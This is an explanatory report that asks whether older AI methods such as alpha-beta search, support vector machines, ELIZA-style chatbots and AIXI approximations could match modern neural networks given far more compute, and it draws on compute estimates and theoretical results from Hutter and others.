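# Could older AI methods match modern AI if given much more compute?

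## What exactly is being asked?

Most of today's prominent AI systems, from chatbots to image classifiers, rely on deep neural networks. These networks consist of many layers of simple arithmetic units with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which a procedure called gradient descent changes in small steps to reduce errors. For decades before these systems became dominant, researchers used other approaches, such as programs that search through possible moves, programs that follow hand-written rules, and statistical methods that count or compare examples. Most of that work ran on computers far weaker than those that now train neural networks. That leaves open whether neural networks overtook the other approaches because they are a better method or because they could use compute (the amount of calculation a system performs) when it became cheap, and how the other approaches would perform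 with much more compute.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) argues against forecasts that start from the computing power of the brain. In the comments, Carl Shulman, an AI forecasting researcher, said that hardware growth had contributed more to AI's progress than growth in human research effort. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, could not see how that claim passed some obvious tests. She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the search method of classic chess programs, could match DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo given some "not-crazy advantage in compute". She also asked whether support vector machines, a statistical method from the 1990s, could match the best image classifiers with such an advantage, or with any amount of compute on the same training data. Her last question was whether chatbots in the style of ELIZA, a 1966 program that matched keywords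 and turned the user's sentences back into questions, could, however much they were scaled up, compete with OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3.

She seems to have expected the answer to all three questions to be no, but the questions don't all hold the same things fixed. The Go question allows a large but limited amount of compute, while the chatbot question allows any amount. The image question comes in both versions, one of which adds a condition about data. Sorting this out requires some knowledge of the methods.

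### Searching and learning

Alpha-beta pruning is a form of tree search. The program builds a tree of possible games by listing its available moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on. At the greatest depth it has time to reach, it scores each position with an evaluation function, a formula that estimates who stands better (in chess, largely by counting pieces). It then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself. Alpha-beta makes the same final choice as a full search but skips branches that can't affect it. Suppose the search has established that move A guarantees a score of +1, and then finds that move B allows a reply leading to −3. It can drop B without examining the opponent's other replies, since B is already worse than A.

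With b legal moves per turn and a look-ahead of d turns, the full search examines about bᵈ positions. Alpha-beta needs only about √(bᵈ) if it happens to examine the best moves first, so it can look twice as far ahead for the same work. The work still grows exponentially with each further turn. With typical figures of 35 legal moves in chess and 250 in Go, each turn multiplies it by about 6 in chess and 16 in Go, even with perfect ordering. A millionfold increase in compute therefore adds nearly eight turns of look-ahead in chess and five in Go, where a game often lasts more than 200 turns.

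Go had a further difficulty, which was that nobody managed to write a good evaluation function for it. Monte Carlo tree search, which the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom named in 2006, can do without one. The program plays a simulated game from the current position to the end, in the simplest version with random moves, and records who won. It does this thousands of times, and the share of wins after a move serves as that move's score. It also concentrates its simulations on promising moves. A common rule is to try next the move with the highest value of

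w/n + c·√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulations that have gone through the move, w the number of those that ended in a win, N the number that have gone through the position as a whole, and c a constant. The win rate w/n favours moves that have done well so far. The square-root term favours moves that the search has hardly tried, and c sets the balance. AlphaGo kept this kind of search and put neural networks inside it, to suggest moves and to judge positions. Kosoy's Go question therefore compares search alone with search plus networks.

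Image classification programs learn from labelled examples instead of following rules written by people. A program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers fit the examples, then classifies new pictures. A support vector machine places the boundary between two classes with the widest possible margin between them. It classifies a new picture by comparing it with some of the training examples, using a measure of similarity chosen by its designer. A deep network also learns from the data which properties of the pictures to compare.

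For text there is a convenient yardstick called log loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next symbol. If the symbol that actually comes had probability p, the cost is −log₂ p bits: one bit for a probability of 1/2, three bits for 1/8, almost nothing for a near certainty. Log loss is the average cost over a text of N symbols:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Blind guessing among 26 letters and a space scores about 4.75 bits per character. Arithmetic coding turns any such predictor into a compressor whose output is almost exactly as long as the predictor's total score in bits, so one that averages 2 bits per character can compress a million characters into about 250,000 bytes. This puts word counters, file compressors and GPT-3 on one scale, provided their bits are counted per the same unit of text. The score is an imperfect measure of ability, because spelling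 and common phrases dominate the average, and a model can improve on those without getting better at following an argument.

### Which compute, which data, which target

With unlimited compute, alpha-beta could play Go perfectly, because the game is finite and the search could follow every line of play to its end. Assuming roughly 150 turns with 250 choices each, there are about 10³⁶⁰ such lines, and perfect pruning would still leave about 10¹⁸⁰. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and no physically possible machine could complete the search. For general ability with unlimited compute, one candidate is Marcus Hutter's idealised agent AIXI.

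Unlimited compute helps a support vector machine much less. Training one means solving an optimisation problem with a single best value, and once the program reaches that value, more calculation changes nothing. The designer can use the extra compute to try other similarity measures, but the examples stay the same. This is why Kosoy's condition about the training data matters so much. With unlimited labelled pictures, even a crude program that looks up the most similar stored picture would nearly always find a close match. The answer to the image question can therefore be yes or no, depending on how much labelled data is allowed. Labelling takes human time, which compute can't directly replace.

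An ELIZA-style chatbot would gain almost nothing from extra compute, because its abilities come from rules that people write. A machine a thousand times larger would run the same rules faster, but improving the chatbot would require people to write more of them. A fairer comparison with GPT-3 would use methods that learn from text without neural networks, such as n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of what followed the same preceding words.

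The answer also depends on whether older methods must match modern AI on individual tasks or produce one system that can do many. AlphaGo only plays Go, whereas GPT-3 drew attention because a single model could translate, answer questions and do some arithmetic without separate training for each. Older methods might match modern systems on many tasks, using a separate program for each, without bringing anyone closer to building a general system. The level of performance matters too. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano noted that hardware looks like the larger influence on reaching the chess level of 1995, and software on reaching that of 2015.

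### What counts as an older method

In this report, "older methods" means AI methods that do not rely on training deep neural networks. The definition ignores dates because some neural network methods are older than some of the alternatives. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, a neural network with one trained layer, dates from the late 1950s. Gradient-descent training of networks with several layers became popular in the 1980s, before support vector machines took their modern form and two decades before Monte Carlo tree search was named. AlphaGo combined networks trained by gradient descent with Monte Carlo tree search, the newer of the two methods.

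Some individual programs also mix older and modern methods. The chess engine Stockfish relied for years on a hand-designed evaluation function, but since 2020 its releases have included a small neural network of a type called NNUE, which is fast enough to run inside an ordinary alpha-beta search. When Christiano compared old and new engines, he chose Stockfish 8, from 2016, over the NNUE engines because he wanted to consider only the compute an engine uses while it plays, not the compute used to develop it. Some of the strongest text compressors also combine the predictions of many counting models using a small neural network that learns as it reads the file. A good score from such a hybrid program is weak evidence about older methods unless someone has also tested it without the network.

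A fair comparison has to count the compute a method uses in development and training as well as during play. Even a hand-made chess evaluation function can take compute to develop. Shulman listed refining these functions among the ways more compute had helped researchers.

### How large are present budgets?

Kosoy did not say how large an advantage could be and still count as "not-crazy", but present compute budgets offer a way to put numbers on it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications). The last column of the table shows Grok 4's training compute divided by that of each earlier system.

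| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4's budget as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (image classifier) | 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 1 billion |
| AlphaGo Lee (Go) | 2016 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | about 260,000 |
| GPT-3 (language) | 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | about 1,600 |
| CoAtNet (image classifier) | 2021 | 4.3 × 10²² | about 12,000 |
| GPT-4 (language and images) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | about 24 |
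| Grok 4 (language and images) | 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

The training run for xAI's Grok 4 is the largest for which Epoch AI gives a figure. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $490 million and took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, but warns that it relied on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Bigger runs have probably happened since. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the largest run of 2026 at around 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but this is one forum author's guess. The published figures are rough too. When a developer discloses too little and Epoch AI has to infer compute from benchmark scores, the result is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Errors of that size hardly matter here because the gaps under discussion are many factors of ten.

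A generous upper limit on the compute a laboratory could give an older method is what a leading AI company buys in a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and the infrastructure around it at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. A year's spending at that rate would pay for about eighty training runs at Grok 4's price, or some 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This limit is very generous because it assumes the company uses its machines for nothing else. It is about 100,000 times the compute used to train GPT-3, a million times CoAtNet's and 20 million times AlphaGo's. On the most liberal reading, then, a "not-crazy" increase in compute could be as large as five orders of magnitude for language, six for the image classifiers of 2021 and seven for Go.

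The limit on available compute is also rising. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and at that pace it grows another thousandfold in a little over four years. An amount of extra compute that looked absurd in 2021 may be ordinary by 2030, but searching all 10¹⁸⁰ lines of play in Go will still be impossible.

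### How far extra compute carries a method

Mark Xu, another participant in the 2021 discussion, answered Kosoy with a simple model. He proposed that every method has a useful compute range, within which more compute improves performance and above which returns diminish steeply. In his model, old methods have fairly small ranges, within which old and new methods perform about equally well. New methods turn compute into performance more efficiently, and their ranges extend much further up. For example, Xu suggested that on a small budget, switching from alpha-beta to AlphaGo might improve performance no more than about a tenfold increase in compute would, though he said he had no idea whether this was true.

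Nearly every method, including neural networks, has diminishing returns in the sense that it gains less from each additional FLOP as its budget grows. Xu's idea is therefore meaningful only if gains are measured per tenfold increase in compute. Within the range, each tenfold increase brings a noticeable improvement, while above it the next tenfold increase brings very little.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, says in a passage quoted on Willison's blog that he is not sure what he would have done with a computer ten times bigger in about 2011, but that after the GPT-3 paper he would have known exactly. This is one person's memory, and it covers the neural networks of 2011 as well as their rivals. It therefore gives more support to the idea that methods can use extra compute only over a limited range than to any claim about which methods have that limit.

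The model separates cases that Kosoy's questions don't distinguish. Suppose one plots performance against compute for an older method and a newer one. If the horizontal distance between the curves is constant, the older method needs the same multiple of compute at every level of performance, and that multiple answers "could it match?" If the distance grows, the multiple rises with the level one wants to reach. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls innovations of this sort, which have a greater effect at larger training budgets, "scale-dependent." If the older curve flattens out below the modern level, no multiple is enough. A support vector machine on fixed data must flatten, because more compute can't improve it once its training problem is solved. Alpha-beta search in Go never flattens for good, since a deep enough search plays perfectly, but it could improve so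 slowly that it would never match modern methods in practice.

Xu also argued that if new methods mainly let performance keep rising as hardware grows, then most of the rise should count as hardware progress, even though the methods "unlocked" it. Kosoy was suspicious of this. She saw no reason why one smooth relation between compute and performance should hold across very different algorithms. She also pointed out that once an algorithm has reached diminishing returns, matching a later one might take a "truly astronomical" number of FLOP, and it is then unclear what it means to express the later system's abilities in terms of the earlier one's compute. Her objection is sound when applied to dividing credit between hardware and methods, but it doesn't undermine the idea of a useful compute range, because one can measure where a method's returns fall off. To support his model, Xu cited one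 published comparison, between transformers, the network design behind GPT-3, and LSTMs, an earlier design that reads text one symbol at a time. Both are neural networks, and he offered no measurements for the older methods in Kosoy's questions.

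## Would AIXI succeed with unlimited compute, and how much would it need?

Alpha-beta search and support vector machines each do one kind of job, and unlimited compute can at best make them do it perfectly. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a mathematical definition of an agent meant to learn any task from experience. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), he points out that unlimited compute makes perfect chess trivial but not driving a car, because nobody has stated precisely what problem a driver solves. Without that statement, a program that tries every possibility can't test whether any of them is a solution.

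AIXI combines a method of prediction, which the American researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, with a method of planning that resembles game-tree search.

### Prediction with every possible program

Solomonoff induction treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Suppose the data so far are 010101. One program prints 01 forever, another prints 010101 and then only zeros, and a third prints a long stored list of digits that starts the same way. Solomonoff induction keeps every program that reproduces the data but gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times as much weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces this approach to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

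If someone fed a computer random bits from coin flips, 2^(−ℓ) would be the chance that the flips spelled out that particular program. The probability of seeing data that begin with x is then the chance that a random program prints something beginning with x:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

The predicted probability of a symbol coming next is ξ of the data followed by that symbol, divided by ξ of the data alone. Programs that got the last symbol wrong drop out of the sum, and the others keep their relative weights.

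The main result about this method takes only a few lines to derive. Let K be the length of the shortest program that prints the whole sequence. That program is one of the terms in the sum, so ξ never falls below 2^(−K), however long the sequence gets. The total log loss is −log₂ ξ, so it never exceeds K bits. If the data are partly random, K becomes the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities, and Solomonoff induction loses at most K bits more in total than a predictor that knew those probabilities from the start. Solomonoff's own version, as Hutter presents it, bounds the squared errors in the predicted probabilities:

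Σₜ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ ½ · ln 2 · K(μ), apart from a small constant

Here μₜ is the true probability that bit t is a 0, ξₜ is the predicted probability, E is the average over the sequences that could occur, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. The sum over infinitely many bits is finite, so the errors must shrink towards zero.

Suppose a program of one million bytes could predict English text as well as anything can. Over a billion characters, Solomonoff induction would do worse than that program by at most 8 million bits, or 0.008 bits per character, despite starting with no knowledge of English. The bound doesn't depend on running time, so it would hold even if the program took longer than the age of the universe to run.

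The same reasoning covers neural networks. Suppose a 1,000-byte program trains a network on a million labelled pictures, one at a time, and predicts each label before learning from it. The total log loss of Solomonoff induction on those labels then exceeds the network's by at most 8,000 bits, again 0.008 bits per picture. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, likewise argues that the right comparison is with a network's design and training procedure, not with an already trained network. The bound covers the total loss over the whole run, so it doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy at the end. Still, for the version of Kosoy's image question that allows any amount of compute but keeps the training data the same, it makes the answer close to yes in theory. Unlimited compute lets Solomonoff induction learn from little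 data, which a support vector machine with a fixed similarity measure can't do.

Hutter uses the example of a coded message to show that a problem can require little data but a lot of computation. Someone who knows the public key in RSA encryption can decode messages by finding the two prime factors of a large number. The instructions for this are short, so AIXI would have almost nothing to learn. Carrying them out takes an impossibly long time, but the theory assumes that AIXI has unlimited computing time.

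### From prediction to action

AIXI acts in turns. On turn k it takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. Its hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input and print percepts. On each turn it chooses

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum covers every program q that would print the percepts e₁ … eₘ in response to the actions a₁ … aₘ. This sum serves as ξ. Because these percepts and actions include the real history up to turn k, programs that contradict that history contribute nothing. The square brackets hold the total reward from now until turn m, the last turn that counts. Each Σ(e) adds up the possible percepts on one turn, weighted by how probable the remaining programs make them, and each max(a) picks the best action on that turn. The "arg max" at the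 front means that AIXI takes the action that achieves the maximum.

Apart from the weights, AIXI's procedure is expectimax, a version of the previous section's tree search that averages over the possible replies instead of assuming the worst one.

For example, suppose only two programs fit the history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, and only one turn remains. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 80%. Under the shorter program, moving left earns 1 and moving right earns nothing; under the longer one, left earns nothing and right earns 5. The expected rewards are 0.8 for left and 1.0 for right, so AIXI goes right, even though left is better under the more probable program. If more turns remained, the expected reward of an action that reveals which program is correct would also include the gains from better choices later. The formula therefore produces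 some exploration without a separate rule for it.

### Why no computer can run it

To calculate the weights exactly, a computer would have to determine which programs will ever print the right data. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing its next symbol might print it on the next step or never, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell these cases apart. A computer can approximate the sum by running all programs side by side and adding each program's weight once it has reproduced the data. This estimate never falls, but there is no general way to calculate how far it is below the true sum.

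AIXI is even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that it has no anytime algorithm, meaning one that may revise its answer repeatedly but must eventually settle on the right one, even if it never signals that it has settled. One difficulty is that AIXI must identify the best action exactly, and no finite approximation can establish whether two actions have equal values or differ by a tiny amount. They did find an anytime algorithm for agents whose expected reward comes within a chosen margin of the best possible. Near-optimal behaviour therefore needs only a finite amount of compute per decision, but nobody can say in advance how much.

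### Does unlimited compute guarantee success?

All these definitions depend on a choice of programming language, or in the theory's terms a universal Turing machine, because the same program can be short in one language and long in another. The choice matters little for prediction, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another, so K changes by at most the translator's length. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that there is no comparable limit on how much the choice can affect AIXI, although Hutter had thought in 2003 that AIXI depended on it only "slightly".

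Acting is harder than predicting because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the consequences of the action it took. In one world, the first action might decide between maximum reward forever and none forever, and in a second world the two outcomes might be swapped. No agent can do well in both, so a general bound like Solomonoff's is impossible for agents. Hutter had recognised this and relied on weaker properties, such as Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that does nothing. For any two policies, they could construct a world that rewards the first policy's choice at a point where the two differ and punishes the second's.

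Leike and Hutter's most damaging construction is the "dogmatic prior". It takes any rule of behaviour π that a computer can follow, with average rewards between 0 and 1, and adds a hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. They found a valid universal machine that gives this hypothesis a weight of 1/(1 + ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. With ε = 0.01, the weight is about 99%. Departing from π is then worth at most 0.0099 to the agent, because it sees only about a 1% chance of any reward afterwards. If the expected reward from following π is more than 0.01, AIXI follows π. As long as it does, the normal hypotheses and the punishing one predict the same percepts, so nothing the agent sees changes their relative weights. AIXI could spend its life predicting only every third bit correctly, which is worse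 than the half it would get right by tossing a coin.

This machine is contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that it should count as unnatural, but it is hard to write a rule that excludes it. One proposal is to allow only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine. On the dogmatic machine, a translator for the standard one takes only 7 bits when ε is 0.01, and the translator in the other direction is short if π is simple, so this rule can still allow the dogmatic machine. The proposal also doesn't specify the standard machine. The physicist Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive a natural machine from how easily machines simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adapts the dogmatic construction to other classes of environments, so the problem isn't limited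 to the original class.

The theorems prove that there are machines with which AIXI fails. They don't prove that it would fail with an ordinary programming language, but no one has shown that such a language is safe either. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour. In pure prediction tasks where it plans only one step ahead, threats about the distant future don't affect it, so Solomonoff's guarantee still holds for predicting text or labels. The doubt is about agents that plan further ahead.

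More compute can't remove that doubt, because AIXI already evaluates every hypothesis. More exploration can help. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds exploratory actions, and its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever machine it uses. But it takes some actions that it calculates will very probably be disastrous. The average shortfall also goes to zero for an agent stuck in a trap, because it is measured against the best reward achievable from there. Hutter noted that a robot may work perfectly until its battery runs flat, which leaves too little time to learn about recharging. He concluded that such a robot can't start from scratch, however good its learning method is.

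A separate objection is that AIXI considers only computable hypotheses but is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses correctly describes a world that contains an AIXI agent. Two AIXI agents in the same game could never arrive at the correct theory of each other, and neither could represent itself as a part of the world that others can predict or damage.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, including Hutter, rebuilt the theory to deal with this in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Their agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe with the agent inside. Its predictions can become accurate only if the true universe is among the hypotheses, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. To meet this condition, Meulemans and colleagues used reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions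 about the probable output of programs that can themselves consult the device. The oracles avoid paradox by answering at random in borderline cases. Agents with such an oracle can make consistent predictions about each other.

This answers the objection that the theory can't describe an agent that is part of the world it models, but it replaces one idealised device with another. It also probably doesn't solve the problem of dogmatism. The agents converge on behaviour that is best according to their own beliefs, which can remain wrong about actions they never try. The embedding problem hardly matters for the comparisons Kosoy raised, because Go positions, photographs and old text don't contain the program that processes them.

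### Versions with a finite budget

AIXItl, the version that a computer could in principle run, chooses among all programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. A program could get its action chosen by outputting a huge estimate, so AIXItl first checks every string of a chosen length l_P to see whether it is a valid proof, in a formal logic, that some program never overestimates its expected reward. It keeps only the programs with such a proof and, on every turn, runs each of them for up to t steps.

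Each decision takes on the order of t·2^l steps. In his original report, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter aimed for a system that would take c·t steps for some constant c, and the constant turned out to be 2^l. The filter takes a further l_P²·2^(l_P) steps once, at the start. This is usually the larger of the two numbers, because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program.

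In return, AIXItl matches or beats the estimate of every agent within the limits that has a short enough proof. This requirement is severe because nobody knows how to prove a useful lower bound on a trained neural network's rewards across all computable worlds, even if the network acts very well. Without such a proof, AIXItl would discard the network or credit it with an estimate of zero. Hutter accepted that some programs might produce good actions without being able to justify them, but he doubted that good action and justification could be completely separate in complex agents. Today's networks seem to be strong evidence against that doubt, at least if justification means formal proof.

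When a computer can check answers quickly, a search doesn't need proofs about programs. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, works on such problems. An example is finding the factors of a number, where multiplication checks the answer. It proceeds in phases with a total budget T of 2 steps, then 4, then 8 and so on. In each phase a program of ℓ bits gets T·2^(−ℓ) steps. The programs use a code in which none is the beginning of another, which guarantees that these shares add up to no more than T. A program that needs t* steps, including the check, gets enough time once T reaches 2^ℓ·t*. All the phases up to that point add up to less than 2T, which gives the bound in Chedid (2017), *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*:

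total time < 2^(ℓ+1) · t*

If a 20-bit program solves the problem in 1,000 steps, Levin search finds the answer in about 2 billion steps, which a computer can do in moments. If the program has 100 bits and the same running time, the search takes about 2.5 × 10³³ steps. The slowdown compared with running the program directly stays the same for larger instances of the problem, so theorists can call the method optimal up to a constant factor, even when that factor is enormous.

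Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, managed to take the exponential factor off the main term. His algorithm starts from a formal description of the problem, such as a slow program that solves it. A tenth of the computing time goes to listing proofs that some program p gives the same answers within a time limit t_p. Another tenth goes to calculating those limits for the case at hand, and the remaining 80% to running the program with the lowest limit so far. On input x the total time is at most

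5·t_p(x) + d_p·time_{t_p}(x) + c_p

where time_{t_p}(x) is the time needed to calculate the limit t_p(x), and d_p and c_p are constants that don't depend on x. Take the multiplication of two n × n tables of numbers, which takes about 2n³ operations by the school method. If a provably correct method exists that needs only about n²·log n, Hutter's algorithm will match it to within a factor of five on large enough tables, although nobody has discovered the method yet.

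The constants now contain the exponential term. Hutter puts c_p at 40·2^(L+1) times a quantity that grows with L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of only 1,000 bits, about as much as 125 characters of text, makes it roughly 10³⁰⁹ steps. In a variant that Chedid proposes, the exponential term still matters unless the problem is so large that solving it takes longer than finding the proof. The variant's stated running time replaces that term with a factor that grows with the square of the proof's length, but the derivation assumes that the search stops by time t_p(x), and the algorithm doesn't look at a proof of L bits until its budget has reached 2^L.

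Hutter also limits his result to well-specified problems and says that it "does not help at all" with poorly specified ones. Recognising a cat and answering a question helpfully are poorly specified, because nobody has a formal description of the right answers from which the search for proofs could start.

### What exhaustive search costs

Suppose testing one program takes only a million operations. The number of programs doubles with each bit of length, so N operations are enough to test every program up to about log₂(N/10⁶) bits long.

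| Budget | Operations | Programs covered, up to about |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 69 bits |
| A year of a leading company's compute spending | 4 × 10²⁸ | 75 bits |
| One estimate for repeating the evolution of nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 116 bits |
| Everything in the universe since the Big Bang | 10¹²⁰ | 379 bits |

Each tenfold increase in compute lets the search cover programs 3.3 bits longer. Grok 4's compute budget is enough to search all programs of fewer than nine characters, and the universe's is enough for programs of up to about 47 characters.

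The last budget comes from *Computational capacity of the universe*, by the physicist Seth Lloyd. Quantum mechanics limits how many elementary operations a system can perform per second, in proportion to its energy. Lloyd multiplied the limit per unit of energy by the energy of all the matter in the part of the universe we could have observed, and then by the universe's age of about 10¹⁰ years. He ignored factors of two or π, so the result is only accurate to about an order of magnitude, but even a thousandfold error would change the table's last entry by only about ten bits. Lloyd's operations are also smaller than a FLOP (flipping a single bit counts as one), so counting each as a FLOP overstates what the search could do.

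Now suppose the program worth finding is 1,000 bytes long and trains a neural network using 10²⁵ operations. There are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, or about 10²⁴⁰⁸. Running each for 10²⁵ operations would take about 10²⁴³³ operations in total. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports, it would pass Lloyd's figure for the whole universe in about 130 years and reach 10²⁴³³ operations in about 3,400.

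The calculation assumes that a 1,000-byte program is enough, that no much shorter program would work, and that the searcher can test whether a program succeeds. It also assumes that every candidate runs for the full time. Most random programs would crash or loop almost immediately, but even if testing each one took a single operation, the total would fall only to 10²⁴⁰⁸ operations.

The assumption that only one program works matters much more. Real programs contain many arbitrary choices, so many variants would succeed, and the search would need to find only one. If 7,000 of the 8,000 bits could take any value, one program in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ would work, and the search would need about 10³⁰¹ attempts, which is far fewer but still impossibly many. A quantum computer would also need too many, because the best general quantum search only reduces the number of attempts to its square root, about 10¹⁵⁰.

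Xu's useful compute range has no upper end for AIXItl and Levin search, because extra compute always lets them consider longer programs. But each tenfold increase in compute adds so little length that no available budget would let them consider programs nearly as long as those researchers already write.

People found training programs for neural networks without trying 10²⁴⁰⁸ alternatives, so there must be much better ways to search. Chedid describes one that Solomonoff suggested in the 1980s, which is to store the solutions to earlier problems and build new programs out of references to them. With a library of 1,000 useful routines, each reference takes about 10 bits. A program of 20 such references takes 200 bits instead of thousands, and the number of candidates falls to about 10⁶⁰. That is still too many to test one by one, but more than 2,300 orders of magnitude fewer. This reduction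 depends on having the right library, which someone or something must first build.

Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force search fails in practically every domain beyond toy problems, and that progress comes from better starting assumptions, rules of thumb and shortcuts for estimating which options are promising. Gradient descent is one such shortcut, since it follows the slope of the error instead of trying changes blindly. The figures above rule out blind enumeration as a rival to gradient descent, but not older methods that search a smaller space of programs or models more cleverly, as working approximations such as MC-AIXI do.

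## What did working approximations of AIXI achieve?

One way to avoid searching all programs is to consider far fewer hypotheses, of a kind that a computer can average quickly. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) took this approach in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. They describe their agent, MC-AIXI, as the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. Without using neural networks, it replaces AIXI's exact planning with Monte Carlo tree search, and its mixture over all programs with context tree weighting, a prediction method from 1995.

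### How MC-AIXI plans

An exact planner has to evaluate every action and every percept that could follow it. In a version of Pacman, the hardest of the tests, the agent has 4 actions and each percept is 24 bits long. Each turn of look-ahead therefore multiplies the number of possible futures by about 67 million (4 × 2²⁴). Four turns give about 2 × 10³¹ possible futures, of which MC-AIXI samples 500 per decision.

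The search works much as in the Go programs, with average reward in place of the win rate. Each simulation runs to a fixed planning horizon instead of the end of a game, and samples its percepts from the model's probabilities. During a simulation the model also learns from these percepts, so the search can find actions worth taking for the information they bring. With more simulations, the estimates converge on the values that exact planning would give with the same model.

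### How it learns

Context tree weighting predicts a string one bit at a time. Each of its models is a suffix tree, which looks back through the most recent bits to decide which probability to use. The simplest tree ignores the past and uses one probability throughout. A tree that looks back one bit has two probabilities, one for use after a 0 and one for use after a 1, and a deeper tree can split each of those cases again. The probabilities come from counting. If a context has so far led to a zeros and b ones, the estimated chance of another 1 is

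(b + ½) / (a + b + 1)

This starts at 1/2 and reaches 7/8 after three 1s in a row.

In the string 0101010, with trees that use at most one previous bit as context, the opening 0 serves only as context, which leaves six bits to predict. The tree without context gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2, 3/8, 1/2 and 5/12, which multiply to 5/1024. The tree with one bit of context makes separate predictions after a 0 and after a 1. Only 1s follow 0s and only 0s follow 1s, so each group of three bits gets a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 5/6 = 5/16, and all six bits together get 25/256, or 100/1024. Both trees started with a weight of one half, so the tree with context now has 20 times the weight of the other, or about 95% of the total. It gives a 7/8 chance that the next bit is a 1, while the tree without context gives 1/2. The weighted average is 6/7, or about 86%.

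For deeper trees, the method repeats this half-and-half mixing at every possible split:

P = ½ · P_count + ½ · P₀ · P₁

Here P_count is the probability from the counts in one context, and P₀ and P₁ are the formula's results for the two contexts that extend it one bit further back, with a 0 or a 1. At the top of the tree, the formula gives the exact weighted average over every suffix tree up to the maximum depth. Trees with more splits get less weight, much as longer programs do in Solomonoff's method. At a depth of 96 bits, which MC-AIXI used in several tests, the number of trees has more than 10²⁸ digits, but each new bit changes only the 97 contexts along one path.

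The agent records its actions and percepts in one string, but it predicts only the percepts, using a separate set of trees for each percept bit.

### Results on nine small tasks

Veness and colleagues tested MC-AIXI on nine tasks without giving it the rules. The agent first learned while taking many random actions. They then turned off the random actions and measured its average reward over 5,000 turns. For eight of the tasks, the table shows how much experience and search the agent used to come close to optimal play. The last column gives results for a simpler planner with the same model and number of simulations. This planner tries each first action, follows it with random actions and compares the averages, without building a tree.

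| Task | Turns of experience | Simulations per decision | Reward per turn, MC-AIXI | Reward per turn, no tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
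| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

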